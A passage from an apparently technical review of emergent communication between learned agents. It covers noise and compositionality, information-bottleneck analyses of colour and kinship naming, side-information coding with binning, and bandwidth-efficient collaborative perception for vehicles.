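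A language can also limit the damage from errors without extra symbols, by giving similar objects similar messages. Suppose that the red circle and the green circle swap messages in the four-object language, so that red circle is bb and green circle is ba. At a 10% error rate, the receiver still picks the wrong object 19% of the time, but it gets an average of 0.28 features wrong per message, compared with 0.20 in the original language. For example, if aa turns into ba, the receiver now picks the green circle instead of the red square, and gets both shape and colour wrong.

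The original language is compositional, meaning each symbol stands for one feature. Kuciński and colleagues proved that such languages are the best in general if the training loss grows with the number of wrong features. Their proof assumes one symbol per feature, an alphabet with as many symbols as each feature has values, and an error rate below (a − 1)/a, where a is the number of symbols in the alphabet.

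In their experiment, agents described images of four shapes in four colours, using messages of two symbols from an alphabet of five. The researchers measured compositionality by topographic similarity, the correlation between how different two inputs are and how different their messages are. It rose from 0.79 without noise to 0.87 at 10% noise, then fell. Accuracy declined as noise increased. They caution that in other settings noise could favour error-correcting codes that are not compositional. Their agents had only 25 possible messages for 16 inputs, which left little room for error correction.

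Klamra, Keur and Alhama (2025), in *Noise May Drown Out Words but Foster Compositionality*, let the sender choose the length of its messages, up to a maximum set between two and five symbols. The alphabet had ten symbols, and the receiver chose among five candidates. The inputs were either lists of attributes of everyday concepts or images of coloured shapes. One channel replaced erased symbols with a visible blank, while the other deleted symbols and closed the gap, so the receiver could not tell which were missing. Neither channel altered the end marker. The researchers varied the error rate from 0 to 30% and trained 20 pairs of agents for each setting.

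| Noise and inputs | Length of sent messages as noise rises | Compositional structure of sent messages |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure, attribute lists | Slightly shorter | Stronger at moderate noise |
| Erasure, images | Slightly shorter | No clear pattern |
| Deletion, attribute lists | Longer, almost up to the cap | Almost unchanged |
| Deletion, images | The same or shorter | Stronger at moderate and high noise |

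Noise lowered redundancy per symbol in most settings, although the researchers had expected it to make the sent messages more redundant. Training included a small length penalty, but removing it gave similar results. Accuracy dropped as noise rose in nearly every setting. The researchers conclude that agents often respond to noise with more structure instead of more repetition.

The way they measured redundancy weakens part of this conclusion. They defined it as

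1 − H(M)/H_max(M),

where H_max(M) is the highest entropy that messages of those lengths could have. Their senders chose symbols at random from a learned distribution, so the message entropy H(M) includes variation in wording that says nothing about the target. Under deletion noise with attribute lists, the entropy of the messages rose with noise while their information about the target fell. Their measure counts the added randomness as lower redundancy. But the messages were longer and said less about the target, so each symbol carried less useful information. The agents in this setting probably did use length to protect themselves. With erasure noise the entropy fell as well, so this objection does not apply there.

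Like Vital and colleagues, Klamra and colleagues found that agents trained with noise generally coped better when someone tampered with their messages. They suggest that compositional structure could explain this robustness without redundancy. That is plausible in a game with five candidates, where half a description is often enough. For example, "red" identifies a red hat if nothing else is red. The explanation is less convincing for the agents that found one photograph among 1,024 with half the symbols missing.

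The protection was also specific to the kind of noise used in training. Training with erasures did not make messages more robust to deletions, and it made longer messages about attribute lists less robust to them. Vital and colleagues similarly found that training with blanks gave no advantage when they added noise to the images instead of the messages.

### When the cases get harder than the training

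A message can also be too vague even if it arrives intact. "Dog" identifies a photograph among pictures of cars and airplanes but not among pictures of other dogs. In the factory, the code that names only the toolkit fails when the robot needs to know which machine.

How well a code works for harder choices depends on the choices agents faced in training. Vital and colleagues trained agents on a clean channel and tested them with 4,096 candidates. Agents trained with 16 candidates were 39% accurate, and agents trained with 1,024 were 97% accurate. Both groups sent ten symbols, so the difference came from what the symbols described. Samiei and colleagues point out that fixing this by training on harder cases requires knowing in advance how hard the cases will get.

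They tried adapting the sender after training instead. Their agents trained with 32 candidates and messages of three or four symbols from an alphabet of ten. The tests used 100 candidates and images that were harder to tell apart: two handwritten digits or two shapes instead of one, ImageNet photographs all from the same class, or similar-looking photographs from the COCO collection. The table shows accuracy for their strongest type of agent, with message lengths in brackets where the researchers chose them afterwards.

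| Images | Familiar cases | Harder cases | Harder cases, longer messages | Harder cases, adapted messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 90.1% | 42.0% | 48.1% (8) | 59.4% (10) |
| Shapes | 88.7% | 47.9% | 47.6% (8) | 55.9% (7) |
| ImageNet | 89.7% | 42.7% | 43.9% (6) | 71.1% (6) |
| COCO | 89.3% | 49.7% | 50.4% (8) | 66.5% (6) |

Making the sender write more symbols without adapting it helped by at most six points, because the sender had never learned to put anything useful in the later positions. Agents trained with REINFORCE or Gumbel-Softmax alone did even worse, falling to around 25% on pairs of digits.

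To adapt, the sender uses a module that reads messages, which it trains by playing the game against itself before it plays with the receiver. For a hard case, the sender writes a message, checks whether this module would pick the target from the candidates, and adjusts the weights that generate messages. It repeats this for up to 300 steps and then sends the resulting message. The receiver doesn't change or give feedback.

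Longer messages raised the accuracy of adapted senders, by up to 15 points on the digits. But most of the gain on photographs came from choosing better symbols, since the adapted messages were no longer than the unadapted ones in the same table. Four symbols from an alphabet of ten allow 10,000 messages. If a code spread the images evenly over all of them, the target would share its message with another candidate only about 1% of the time. The trained codes therefore used far less than the full capacity of four symbols.

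Some of the gain comes from the adapted sender using the exact candidates the receiver will see, which the ordinary senders ignore. Samiei and colleagues also tested a version that adapts to a stream of unlabelled test images instead of to each set of candidates. It scored 69.4% on ImageNet and 56.9% on digits, close to the full method, but only 57.9% on COCO and 51.3% on shapes. So knowing the candidates matters more for some images than for others.

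The sender's reader only stands in for the receiver, so with too many adjustment steps the messages came to suit the reader instead of the receiver, and accuracy fell again. Letting the sender change its reader as well made the results unstable or much worse. Adaptation is also slow, taking 44 milliseconds per message for digits on a high-end graphics card, compared with 0.15 for an ordinary message of the same length. It is therefore a way to save symbols only where the sender has computing power to spare and can wait.

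## Do learned vocabularies approach the information-bottleneck limit?

A message can be too vague for the receiver's choices or more specific than the receiver needs. The information bottleneck limits this trade-off by setting a maximum informativeness for each level of complexity. To compute the limit, researchers need to know what each input means to the receiver and how often it comes up. Colour naming is the main test case because psychologists know roughly which colours people can tell apart and linguists have recorded colour names in many languages.

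Human languages and several kinds of trained agents come close to the information-bottleneck limit. How much we can learn about the agents from this depends on the assumed meanings, since under some assumptions every vocabulary reaches the limit.

### Computing the limit for colour

In the World Color Survey, native speakers of 110 languages of nonindustrialised societies named 330 colour chips. In *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) used these names, along with data on English, to estimate how likely speakers of each language are to use a given word for a given chip.

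They treat naming as a signalling game in which the sender has a chip in mind and says a word. The meaning of a chip is a probability distribution over colours, centred on that chip, because people perceive and remember colours imprecisely. The distribution is a Gaussian in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which distance roughly matches how different two colours look. Its standard deviation is 8 units, a distance at which people can comfortably tell two colours apart. The KL divergence between two meanings grows with the square of the distance between their chips, from about 0.7 bits at 8 units to about 2.9 bits at 16 units.

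The model also needs a prior, which gives how often people talk about each chip. Zaslavsky and colleagues derived one from each language's naming data, using a rule meant to add as few assumptions as possible. They then used the average of these priors for every language.

Write M for the sender's meaning, W for the word and U for the colour. Complexity is I(M;W) and informativeness is I(W;U). The ideal receiver interprets a word as the average of all the meanings it might stand for, weighted by how likely each one is. If m̂ is that interpretation, the error that remains is

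average of D(m‖m̂) = I(M;U) − I(W;U).

The perceptual model fixes I(M;U), so making a vocabulary more informative is the same as reducing this error.

For each value of β above 1, an algorithm finds the vocabulary that minimises I(M;W) − β I(W;U). These ideal vocabularies trace a curve that no vocabulary can exceed. At one end a single word covers every colour, and at the other each chip has its own word. A language's efficiency loss measures how far it falls short of this curve. To calculate it, the researchers find the β at which the language's value of I(M;W) − β I(W;U) is closest to the minimum, then divide the gap by β to convert it to bits of informativeness.

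### How close human languages come

An earlier, shorter paper by the same team, *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (2018), reports an average efficiency loss of 0.18 bits, compared with 0.70 under an older theory that measures complexity by counting colour words. The ideal vocabularies also resembled the real ones, with an average dissimilarity of 0.18, compared with 0.47 under the older theory.

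The best-fitting β was only slightly above 1 for every language. The slope of the curve is 1/β, so at these values another bit of complexity would still add almost a bit of informativeness. The theory doesn't explain why β is so close to 1, since every point on the curve is equally efficient.

The theory does explain why speakers of the same language disagree about some colours. When β is finite, the ideal vocabulary has soft boundaries, so borderline chips can get either of two names. The theory also suggests how vocabularies might grow. As β rises, new categories appear at particular values, in much the same order that the anthropologist Brent Berlin and the linguist Paul Kay proposed in 1969: dark and light first, then red, then green and yellow, then blue. In *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) describe a direct test of such change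 in Nafaanra, a language of Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, which gained colour terms over 40 years and stayed close to the limit throughout.

Zaslavsky and colleagues tested whether most reasonable vocabularies might score well by building 39 hypothetical variants of each language's naming system, rotating the whole system around the hue circle. The actual system had a better trade-off than all of its variants in 93% of the languages.

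This test shows that real languages put their boundaries in good places, but it doesn't show that good vocabularies are rare. Suppose that colours lie on a line 100 units long, that all are equally common, and that every meaning has a standard deviation of 8. A two-word vocabulary with its boundary in the middle has a complexity of 1 bit and an informativeness of 0.79 bits. Moving the boundary to 40 lowers these to 0.97 and 0.76 bits, so the vocabulary is almost exactly as efficient. But if the two words alternate in four stripes, the complexity is still 1 bit and the informativeness drops to about 0.4 bits. On a smooth space, nearly any division into a few compact blocks is efficient, and only scattered categories are inefficient.

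The prior may also favour the real vocabularies in the rotation test, because it comes from naming data and stays fixed when the vocabularies are rotated.

### Agents trained only to succeed

Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues (2020), in *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication*, trained two agents to communicate about colours. The receiver saw only the word and had to reconstruct the colour. The agents reached a near-optimal trade-off, and the complexity of their vocabularies depended on how much noise the researchers added to the channel.

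Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, used an easier game. The sender saw one of the 330 chips and sent one of 1,024 words, and the receiver had to pick that chip from a pair. The agents trained only on whether the receiver was right. The researchers tested seven minimum distances between the two chips, to represent how finely a community needs to distinguish colours. With 20 random starting points per distance, 60 runs in total reached the required 95% success.

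All 60 vocabularies were close to the limit, within the range of human languages. Their complexity was between 0.84 and 2.8 bits, the same narrow part of the curve that human languages occupy. A separate word for each chip would take 8.4 bits.

The agents could have done better at the game with more complex vocabularies. Chaabouni and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to divide the colours into categories and looked for the simplest division that gave 100% success.

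| Minimum distance between the two chips (percentile of all distances) | Complexity of simplest perfect clustering | Complexity of most successful agents | Their success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20th | 5.39 bits | 2.50 bits | 95.5% |
| 50th | 3.75 bits | 2.68 bits | 98.8% |
| 80th | 3.12 bits | 2.24 bits | 98.8% |

The agents lost at most 5% of their success and saved 0.9 to 2.9 bits, although their training did not penalize complexity. The researchers attribute this to the discrete channel, which had also kept message entropy low in their earlier number and digit games.

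To test this, they made the channel more or less continuous during training, with the minimum distance set at the 50th percentile. Agents trained with REINFORCE, which always sends a single symbol, had the simplest vocabularies. With Gumbel-Softmax, complexity rose with the temperature, and at τ = 10, where the channel is almost continuous, the vocabularies fell clearly short of the limit. Agents can therefore succeed at the game without developing an efficient vocabulary. However, some of the inefficiency may arise because the agents trained with blended words but were tested with single words.

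Larger senders produced even simpler vocabularies, but only when the channel was discrete. Chaabouni and colleagues suggest that a more capable sender uses its extra capacity to communicate using fewer bits.

The game may also explain part of the result. The two chips are never close together in CIELAB, so agents can use one word for neighbouring colours with little effect on their success, but using one word for distant colours can cause errors. This favours the same compact categories that do well under the Gaussian model of meaning.

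Efficient vocabularies are not always human-like. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier, 2023) combined a communication game with iterated learning, in which each generation of agents learns its vocabulary from the previous one. Together, they produced vocabularies that were both efficient and similar to human ones, more clearly than either did alone.

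### Training for utility, informativeness and complexity

The agents in the colour games trained for utility, the reward on the task. Utility and informativeness can favour different vocabularies. *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity* (Tucker, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a passenger who has only two words to tell an inattentive driver the angle of the car. If the only task is to drive straight, the best words mean "straight" and "veering". If the goal is for the driver to recover the angle as well as possible, each word should cover half of all angles. The second vocabulary is worse for driving straight but could be useful for other tasks, such as turning left or right.

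Tucker and colleagues first proposed training agents on all three quantities in 2022. The agents maximise

λ_U × utility − λ_I × distortion − λ_C × complexity,

where distortion is the average divergence between the sender's meaning and the receiver's reconstruction. The three weights λ set the balance. With λ_I and λ_C at zero, this is ordinary training for reward. With λ_U at zero, it is the information bottleneck.

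Their network is called the Vector-Quantized Variational Information Bottleneck, or VQ-VIB. In the main version, a message goes through these steps:

1. The sender's network turns its input into the mean and spread of a Gaussian in a continuous space.
2. The sender draws a random point from that Gaussian.
3. It finds the nearest vector in a codebook, a fixed number of learned vectors that serve as words, and sends that vector.
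4. The receiver reconstructs the sender's input from the vector.
5. The receiver combines this reconstruction with what it sees for itself and acts.

The squared error of the reconstruction measures distortion, up to a constant. The researchers bound complexity variationally, using a standard Gaussian as the prior for the random point. Picking the nearest codebook vector cannot add information about the input, so the bound for the point also holds for the word. Two further loss terms pull the points and the codebook vectors towards each other.

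In a second version, the choice of word is random. The network outputs a fixed point, and codebook vectors nearer to it are more likely to be sent. The prior is uniform over the words, so the complexity penalty also rewards randomness in the sender, as the uniform prior over messages does in Ueda and Taniguchi's account. The training loss also includes a small penalty on the entropy of the words, which favours a smaller vocabulary.

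In the colour game, Tucker and colleagues first trained the agents with equal weights on utility and informativeness, then gradually raised the weight on complexity. The agents merged their words, down to five in one example. The vocabulary was close to the limit at each stage, and together the vocabularies covered the range of complexity in human languages. A low-complexity vocabulary resembled that of Ifugao, a language of the Philippines, and a high-complexity one resembled that of Chiquitano, a language of Bolivia and Brazil.

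| Vocabulary | Average distance from the limit | Average dissimilarity to human languages |
|---|---|---|
| VQ-VIB | 0.024 | 0.151 |
| Codebook agents trained for reward | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Ordinary one-symbol agents trained for reward | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Ideal bottleneck vocabularies | 0 | 0.18 |

The agents' closeness to the limit is less surprising here than in the study by Chaabouni and colleagues, because these agents were trained on nearly the same quantities that define the limit. The similarity to human languages is a more independent result, and it seems to come more from the objective than from the network, since one-symbol agents trained on all three terms scored about as well as VQ-VIB.

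The claim that VQ-VIB is more human-like than the ideal vocabularies is weaker. The comparison pairs each human language with the agents' vocabulary most similar to it. The 0.18 for the ideal vocabularies appears to be the 2018 figure, for which Zaslavsky and colleagues paired each language with the ideal vocabulary that best fitted its efficiency. Choosing pairs by similarity gives the agents an advantage.

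The weight on informativeness had a different benefit. In a navigation task where the sender tells the receiver the location of a target, agents with a higher weight learned faster and earned more reward. Tucker and colleagues found that a higher weight also raised accuracy on unfamiliar inputs in a game with photographs. They trained agents on photographs covering a fifth of the 442 most common object names and tested them on photographs of other things. During training, the two candidate photographs always had different names, so the agents could have earned full reward with one word per name. The informativeness term rewarded them for conveying more.

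To measure how human-like the agents' code was, Tucker and colleagues compared distances between the agents' messages with distances between English words in GloVe, a standard set of word vectors. The two agreed best when the messages were about as informative as the English names people gave the photographs, and agreement declined as the messages became more informative than that.

In VQ-VIB, the receiver gets the codebook vector itself, and similar colours have similar vectors, whereas human words for similar colours don't usually sound alike. In the 2022 experiments, the distance between two messages explained 97% of the variance in the distance between their colours, compared with 76% for one-symbol agents. Tucker and colleagues think this structure is why VQ-VIB earned more reward than other discrete designs at the same complexity.

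Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, object that the 2022 training also let agents share gradients or internal representations, which people cannot do. The 2025 study partly answers this objection. It repeated the colour experiment with REINFORCE, so that no gradients passed between receiver and sender, and the results were largely unchanged.

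### What the assumed meanings decide

The limit depends on which inputs count as similar. In the factory with uncertain toolkits, the 1-bit message that means "1 or 2" or "3 or 4" carries 0.390 bits about the kit, while one that means "1 or 3" or "2 or 4" has the same complexity but carries only 0.007 bits. If the robot instead needs to identify the machine and the kit doesn't matter, both messages carry exactly 1 bit about the machine, and both are on the limit.

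Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik point out that the complexity measure does not depend on the shape of categories. When every meaning has one fixed word, complexity depends only on how often each word occurs. A vocabulary with compact colour categories and one with scattered categories are therefore equally complex if their words occur with the same frequencies. The compact one is better only because of the meanings the analysis assumes.

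Colours have a natural measure of similarity, but not all domains do. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) applies the same model to names for household objects and animals. Le, Lindeman and Alhama (2025), in *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming*, argue that the model makes little sense for family members, since nobody confuses an elder brother with a younger one because of blurred perception. They therefore drop the blurred meanings and measure the receiver's loss L directly:

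L = H(U) − C + average of D(best receiver‖actual receiver).

Here U is the family member, C is the complexity of the vocabulary, and the best receiver interprets each word correctly given the sender's habits. The last term is proportional to the distance from the limit and depends on how well the receiver knows the sender's code. If the receiver knows the code perfectly, the term is zero for every vocabulary, so a language with one word for both grandmothers and nephews would be just as optimal as English.

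Le and colleagues also trained agents to name 32 relatives with single words from a vocabulary of 128. On average over 50 runs, the agents were closer to the limit than simulated human receivers whose interpretations the researchers randomly altered at a rate of 1%. By their own equation, this means the receiver had learned the sender's code well, not that the code grouped relatives sensibly. The agents' complexity was also similar to that of human languages, partly because it grew with training and the researchers used the point at which the agents' accuracy was closest to human accuracy.

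The prior is another assumption that affects both complexity and informativeness, but most studies use the same one for every language. The colour results seem fairly robust to this choice. Zaslavsky and colleagues got similar results when they switched to a uniform prior, as did Chaabouni and colleagues when they switched from a uniform prior to a non-uniform one. Le and colleagues estimated a separate prior for each of four languages by counting phrases such as "my mother" in large collections of text. Relative to the maximum complexity under each language's prior, Vietnamese was less complex than English, Dutch and Spanish, and it lost more information.

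Complexity in bits also differs from what people might find difficult about a language. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik cite a 2025 study by Bruneau-Bongard, Chemla and Brochhagen, which found that adding synonyms often leaves the complexity unchanged. A receiver learns no more from two words used interchangeably for the same colours than from one, but a learner must still memorise both. The same study found that a model with further pressures fitted real languages better than one with only informativeness and complexity.

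Many researchers have proposed that human categories are convex, a simpler property than efficiency. For colour, this means that any colour between two examples of a category also belongs to it. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik report 2026 work by Imel and Zaslavsky, who found that neither convexity nor efficiency implies the other. Efficiency was better at distinguishing real colour vocabularies from hypothetical variants, and convexity added little. Other work from 2026 found that the strength of the relationship between convexity and efficiency depends on the prior and on how distinct the meanings are.

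Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik classify most explanations of this kind as "how-possibly" explanations, which show that a pressure for efficiency could have produced the vocabularies people use, but not that it did. The same is true of the agent experiments. They show that efficient colour naming does not require human biology, but not how human vocabularies became efficient, because a discrete channel, iterated learning and an explicit complexity penalty can each lead to similar vocabularies.

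### Colour names in context

The bottleneck score treats a word as equally informative whatever else is in view, but how specific a word must be depends on the alternatives. Toquebiau and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gualdoni and colleagues that added this context to agents' training by using photographs with a target object and a distractor.

Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, tested whether agents keep human-like categories when they play a game of this kind. They first trained the agents on English colour names that people had used to pick out one colour from three. The agents then played the game with each other and learned from their success. Both sender and receiver saw all three colours.

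The game raised the agents' communication accuracy from 87% to 94% but made their categories less compact. Convexity, the share of a category's convex hull that the category fills, fell from 0.60 to 0.24, compared with 0.32 in the human data. The agents had apparently developed private conventions with their partners.

When one sender played with 30 receivers in turn, convexity rose to 0.31 and accuracy was still 92%. But the agents used fewer colour words, 22 on average instead of 32, and the meanings of the words moved further from English. Showing the agents more examples of rare colour words in the first stage reduced this shift. With 30 receivers and moderately more examples of rare words, the agents used about 30 words with a convexity of 0.37.

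Zhang and colleagues did not measure how far these vocabularies were from the bottleneck limit, and scattered categories are not necessarily inefficient when context helps the receiver. Their results count against the idea that success at a colour game is enough to produce human-like categories, because the agents began with human categories and successful play eroded some of the categories' structure. Chaabouni and colleagues' agents started without a vocabulary and formed mostly compact categories, but their sender never saw the distractor, so it could not use context.

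### Efficient vocabularies can still have inefficient lengths

The agents in these colour and kinship experiments sent one word per message. Since the bottleneck measures ignore length, a vocabulary at the limit could assign its longest words to its most frequent meanings. Tucker and colleagues tested a version of VQ-VIB that joins several codebook vectors into one message. With four vectors, agents identified an unfamiliar photograph among 32 about 60% of the time, more than three times as often as one-symbol agents. Every message had the same number of vectors, so frequent inputs could not get shorter messages.

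For human languages, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik describe a 2021 study by Mollica and colleagues that addressed the two questions together. It examined grammatical markers for tense, number and the source of a speaker's evidence, and supported the idea that more frequent meanings get shorter forms. A similar experiment with agents would need a sender that chooses its own message length, inputs that differ in frequency, and a model of which inputs are similar. The message-length experiments had the first two, and the colour experiments had the third.

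## How much must be sent when the receiver already knows part of the answer?

The bottleneck scores for colour names assume the receiver knows nothing about the colour except how often each one comes up, but many receivers know more. A car that gets a message from another car has its own sensors, and repeating what they show wastes bits. Information theorists call what the receiver already knows "side information". Results from the 1970s give the number of bits it can save, but they apply to agents that encode many inputs together, and most learned codes handle one input at a time.

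### Half a bit in the long run, a whole bit for one reading

Suppose the camera and the repair robot each judge once a minute whether a conveyor belt is running. Running and stopped are equally common, the two agents agree 89% of the time, and the robot must learn the camera's reading, X. Given the robot's own reading, R, the remaining uncertainty about X is H(X|R) = h(0.11) ≈ 0.5 bits.

David Slepian and Jack Wolf proved in 1973 that half a bit per reading is enough if the camera encodes a long run of readings together. The camera does not need access to the robot's readings, and having it would not reduce the number of bits needed.

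Their proof relies on binning, in which the sender names a group of inputs and the receiver uses what it already knows to pick the right input from that group. Suppose the agents take three readings at a time and the robot's string differs from the camera's in at most one place. The camera can then sort the eight possible strings into four bins.

| Message | Camera's readings (1 = running) |
|---|---|
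| 00 | 000 or 111 |
| 01 | 001 or 110 |
| 10 | 010 or 101 |
| 11 | 100 or 011 |

If the robot saw 010 and receives 00, the camera saw either 000 or 111. Only 000 differs from the robot's string in at most one reading, so the robot can recover all three of the camera's bits from the two it received.

When readings agree 89% of the time, 3.4% of blocks of three contain two or three disagreements, and the robot gets every reading in those blocks wrong. The code uses 0.67 bits per reading and leaves 3.4% of readings wrong. Sending two of every three readings and letting the robot guess the third uses the same number of bits and leaves 3.7% wrong, so binning three readings at a time hardly helps. If 1% of blocks may fail, a standard approximation gives about 0.69 bits per reading for blocks of 100 readings and 0.56 for blocks of 1,000.

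A robot that must act on each reading as it arrives cannot use any of this. Whatever the robot saw, the camera may have seen either state, so the two states need different messages. Both messages are equally common, so each carries a full bit. The camera can send fewer bits only by allowing errors. If it sends every other reading, it uses half a bit per reading on average, and the robot gets 5.5% of the readings wrong.

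Aaron Wyner and Jacob Ziv extended the theory in 1976 to receivers that tolerate errors. Their minimum rate is

min [I(X;M) − I(R;M)],

taken over all descriptions M that depend only on X and that let the receiver, using R as well, keep the average distortion within the limit. I(X;M) is the cost of describing the input, and I(R;M) is a discount for the part of the description that the receiver could have predicted. The sender claims the discount by transmitting only the bin that contains M. For the conveyor belt, the minimum at 5.5% errors is about 0.24 bits, half the cost of sending every other reading.

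For single messages, *One-Shot Coding and Applications* (2025) fixes the number of possible messages and bounds the probability that the distortion exceeds a chosen limit.

### When one message at a time is enough

Side information can save bits on a single message if it rules out some inputs completely. Suppose the receiver's thermometer is never more than one degree off, and both agents work in whole degrees. The sender can transmit only the temperature's remainder after division by three, because the three temperatures the receiver considers possible have different remainders. This takes at most 1.58 bits, however wide the range of temperatures.

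If the receiver must always be right, two inputs with different answers can share a message only if the receiver can never make an observation compatible with both. The Guess Number game meets this condition because the receiver knows some digits for certain, so its agents could come close to the minimum with one symbol per number. In a game with the conveyor-belt readings, H(X|R) would be 0.5 bits, but every code that always succeeded would carry at least 1 bit. Comparing a 1-bit code with H(X|R) would therefore make it seem to use twice as many bits as it needs.

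Shared rules of inference are another form of exact side information. In *Semantic Channel Theory*, Xu (2026) studies how much a sender must transmit when the receiver has the same logical rules and can deduce the rest. The number of bits needed depends on the core, the smallest set of facts that implies all the others. If 100 of 1,000 stored facts imply the other 900, identifying a core fact takes 6.6 bits, while identifying any of the 1,000 takes 10. Xu checked the results on one small worked example, so they show how much deduction could save, but not whether trained agents would achieve that saving.

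### Do neural networks discover binning?

Ozyilkan, Ballé and Erkip (2023), in *Neural Distributed Compressor Discovers Binning*, trained a compressor to send one number at a time to a receiver that had a noisy version of the same number. For each number, the sender picked whichever of 32 messages had the lowest expected sum of its length under an ideal entropy coder and a weight times the squared error. The sender never saw the receiver's number, but it could draw samples of what that number might be.

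The trained sender used the same message for several stretches of the number line, spaced at regular intervals, and the receiver used its own number to tell which stretch the sender meant. This is binning, much like the remainders in the thermometer example, though nothing in the network's design required it.

In one experiment, the receiver's number had a variance of 1, and the sender's number was the receiver's number plus noise with a variance of 0.1. The code reached a mean squared error of 0.029 using 2.00 bits. The table compares this bit count with the long-run minimum for the same error.

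| Code | Bits per number |
|---|---|
| Long-run minimum without side information | 2.63 |
| Learned code, one number at a time | 2.00 |
| Long-run minimum with side information | 0.90 |

The learned code thus achieved about a third of the possible saving. Rounding numbers one at a time accounts for roughly a quarter of a bit of the shortfall, and binning them one at a time accounts for most of the rest. Even the 2.00 bits assume an entropy coder that encodes many messages together.

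Ozyilkan and colleagues also trained a version for use with an ideal Slepian–Wolf coder, which bins long runs of messages. This version came closer to the minimum, and its learned part no longer binned. They calculated the Slepian–Wolf coder's rate but did not build the coder.

The type of network matters too. A popular family of compressors passes the input through a smooth function and rounds the result to a whole number. Ozyilkan and colleagues tested one on numbers whose sign the receiver already knew, so the sender needed to convey only the size. At higher rates it did no better than a code that ignored the receiver's knowledge. The 32-message compressor reached the best possible result for single numbers, partly because the receiver knew the sign exactly. The researchers suspect that smooth networks struggle to learn the abrupt jumps that binning requires. *SoftBinary Coding* (2026)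 makes the same distinction between the two types. The symbols in a signalling game are unordered, like the 32 messages, so agents in such games should be able to learn binning where it helps.

*Neural Polar Codes for Source Coding* (2026) builds learned codes for long blocks when the receiver has side information. These codes would suit agents that can wait to collect a full block before sending.

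### Cars that share what they see

In *Rate-Distortion Optimized Communication for Collaborative Perception*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) apply rate-distortion theory to vehicles that share sensor data because one may see what another cannot. The receiver must either label each cell of an overhead map (segmentation) or draw boxes around objects (detection).

They define distortion by the task. The Bayes risk is the lowest average error that any predictor could reach with the information it has. Distortion is the increase in Bayes risk when the receiver gets the message M instead of the sender's entire observation X, while keeping its own observation R. For segmentation this is

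D = H(T|M,R) − H(T|X,R),

averaged over the cells of the map, where T is the right label. Detection adds terms for the location, size and heading of objects. A message can therefore distort the sender's picture badly and still have zero distortion, provided the receiver labels the map as well as it would with the original data.

The minimum rate they derive is

I(T;X|R) − D,

which is what the sender's observation would add to the receiver's knowledge of the answer, minus the loss it can tolerate. Reaching this rate requires a message that meets two conditions:

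- Relevance: H(M|T) = 0, so the message contains nothing except information about the answer.
- No redundancy: I(M;R) = 0, so the message contains nothing that the receiver's own observation would help to predict.

The theorem states that this rate is the exact minimum of I(X;M), but the proof shows only that I(X;M) cannot be lower. Often no message meets both conditions. In the conveyor-belt example the formula gives 0.5 bits, but a message that settles a single reading has 1 bit of mutual information with it, and only an empty message about that reading is independent of the robot's view. Bins over blocks of readings can meet both conditions. In the three-reading code, if the four possible patterns of disagreement are equally likely, the robot's readings don't help to predict the message, yet the message and those readings together identify the camera's string. The formula is therefore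 best understood as a long-run limit, which a car that has to send each frame as it comes may not reach.

Their system, RDcomm, approximates the conditions in several steps:

1. The sender turns its sensor data into a grid of features and replaces each feature with entries from two learned codebooks, one coarse and one fine.
2. It drops the cells where the task network is not confident of finding anything.
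3. It encodes the remaining entries with a Huffman code, giving shorter codewords to entries with higher total confidence in the training data.
4. It sends the coarse entries as a preview.
5. The receiver compares the preview with its own features, using a network trained to tell whether two features come from the same place. A close match means that the receiver already has the information.
6. The sender transmits the full code only for the cells that did not match, and the receiver smooths over the gaps.

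Charalambous and colleagues note that agents with partial views have to infer what the others know, which takes a lot of computation and communication. Side-information coding avoids this difficulty by assuming the statistics are known in advance. RDcomm addresses it with the preview, which lets the receiver judge for itself what it already knows. The published communication volume includes the preview but not the receiver's reply about which cells to send.

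Liu and colleagues tested RDcomm on DAIR-V2X, real recordings from a vehicle and a roadside unit, and OPV2V, a simulation with several vehicles. They compared it with CodeFilling, the earlier method that sent the least data. For detection, RDcomm sent 13 to 15 times less data than CodeFilling on DAIR-V2X and 54 to 108 times less on OPV2V. For segmentation, it sent 8 times less. The table shows how slowly detection on DAIR-V2X worsened as the messages shrank. The score is average precision, counting a box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least 30%.

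| Detection score | Total bits | Bits for the preview |
|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 9,054 | 882 |
| 0.79 | 449 | 49 |
| 0.76 | 166 | 19 |

The confidence-weighted Huffman code reduced the volume by 83% for detection compared with fixed-length codewords, and by 30% compared with a Huffman code based on how often each entry occurs. No code for separate entries can beat a Huffman code built from the frequencies of the entries actually sent, so the frequencies used for the ordinary code presumably included entries in background cells that the sender later dropped, and confidence weighting corrects for this. Choosing cells with the matching network saved a further 60% compared with earlier selection rules.

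Liu and colleagues also compared RDcomm with its theoretical minimum for segmentation without the receiver's own view. RDcomm used 4 bits per cell and kept 95% of the score that uncompressed features achieved with 4,096 bits. They took the minimum to be 2 bits, since there are four labels and log₂ 4 = 2. But the true minimum is 2 bits only if all four labels are equally common and neighbouring cells are unrelated. Most maps are more predictable than that, so RDcomm could be using much more than twice the minimum.

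### Agents that can distinguish different things

The receiver's knowledge may also be coarser than the sender's because the receiver has less memory. In *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*, Nixon (2026) models an agent as a controller with a fixed number of memory states in a world it only partly observes. Two histories of observations count as the same for an agent if every controller of its size would face the same future observations after both. This groups histories into classes, which are at least as fine for an agent with more memory as for one with less.

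If the receiver has less memory, each of its classes may contain several of the sender's, and the message has to say which one applies. When all classes are equally common, this takes

log₂(sender's classes) − log₂(receiver's classes)

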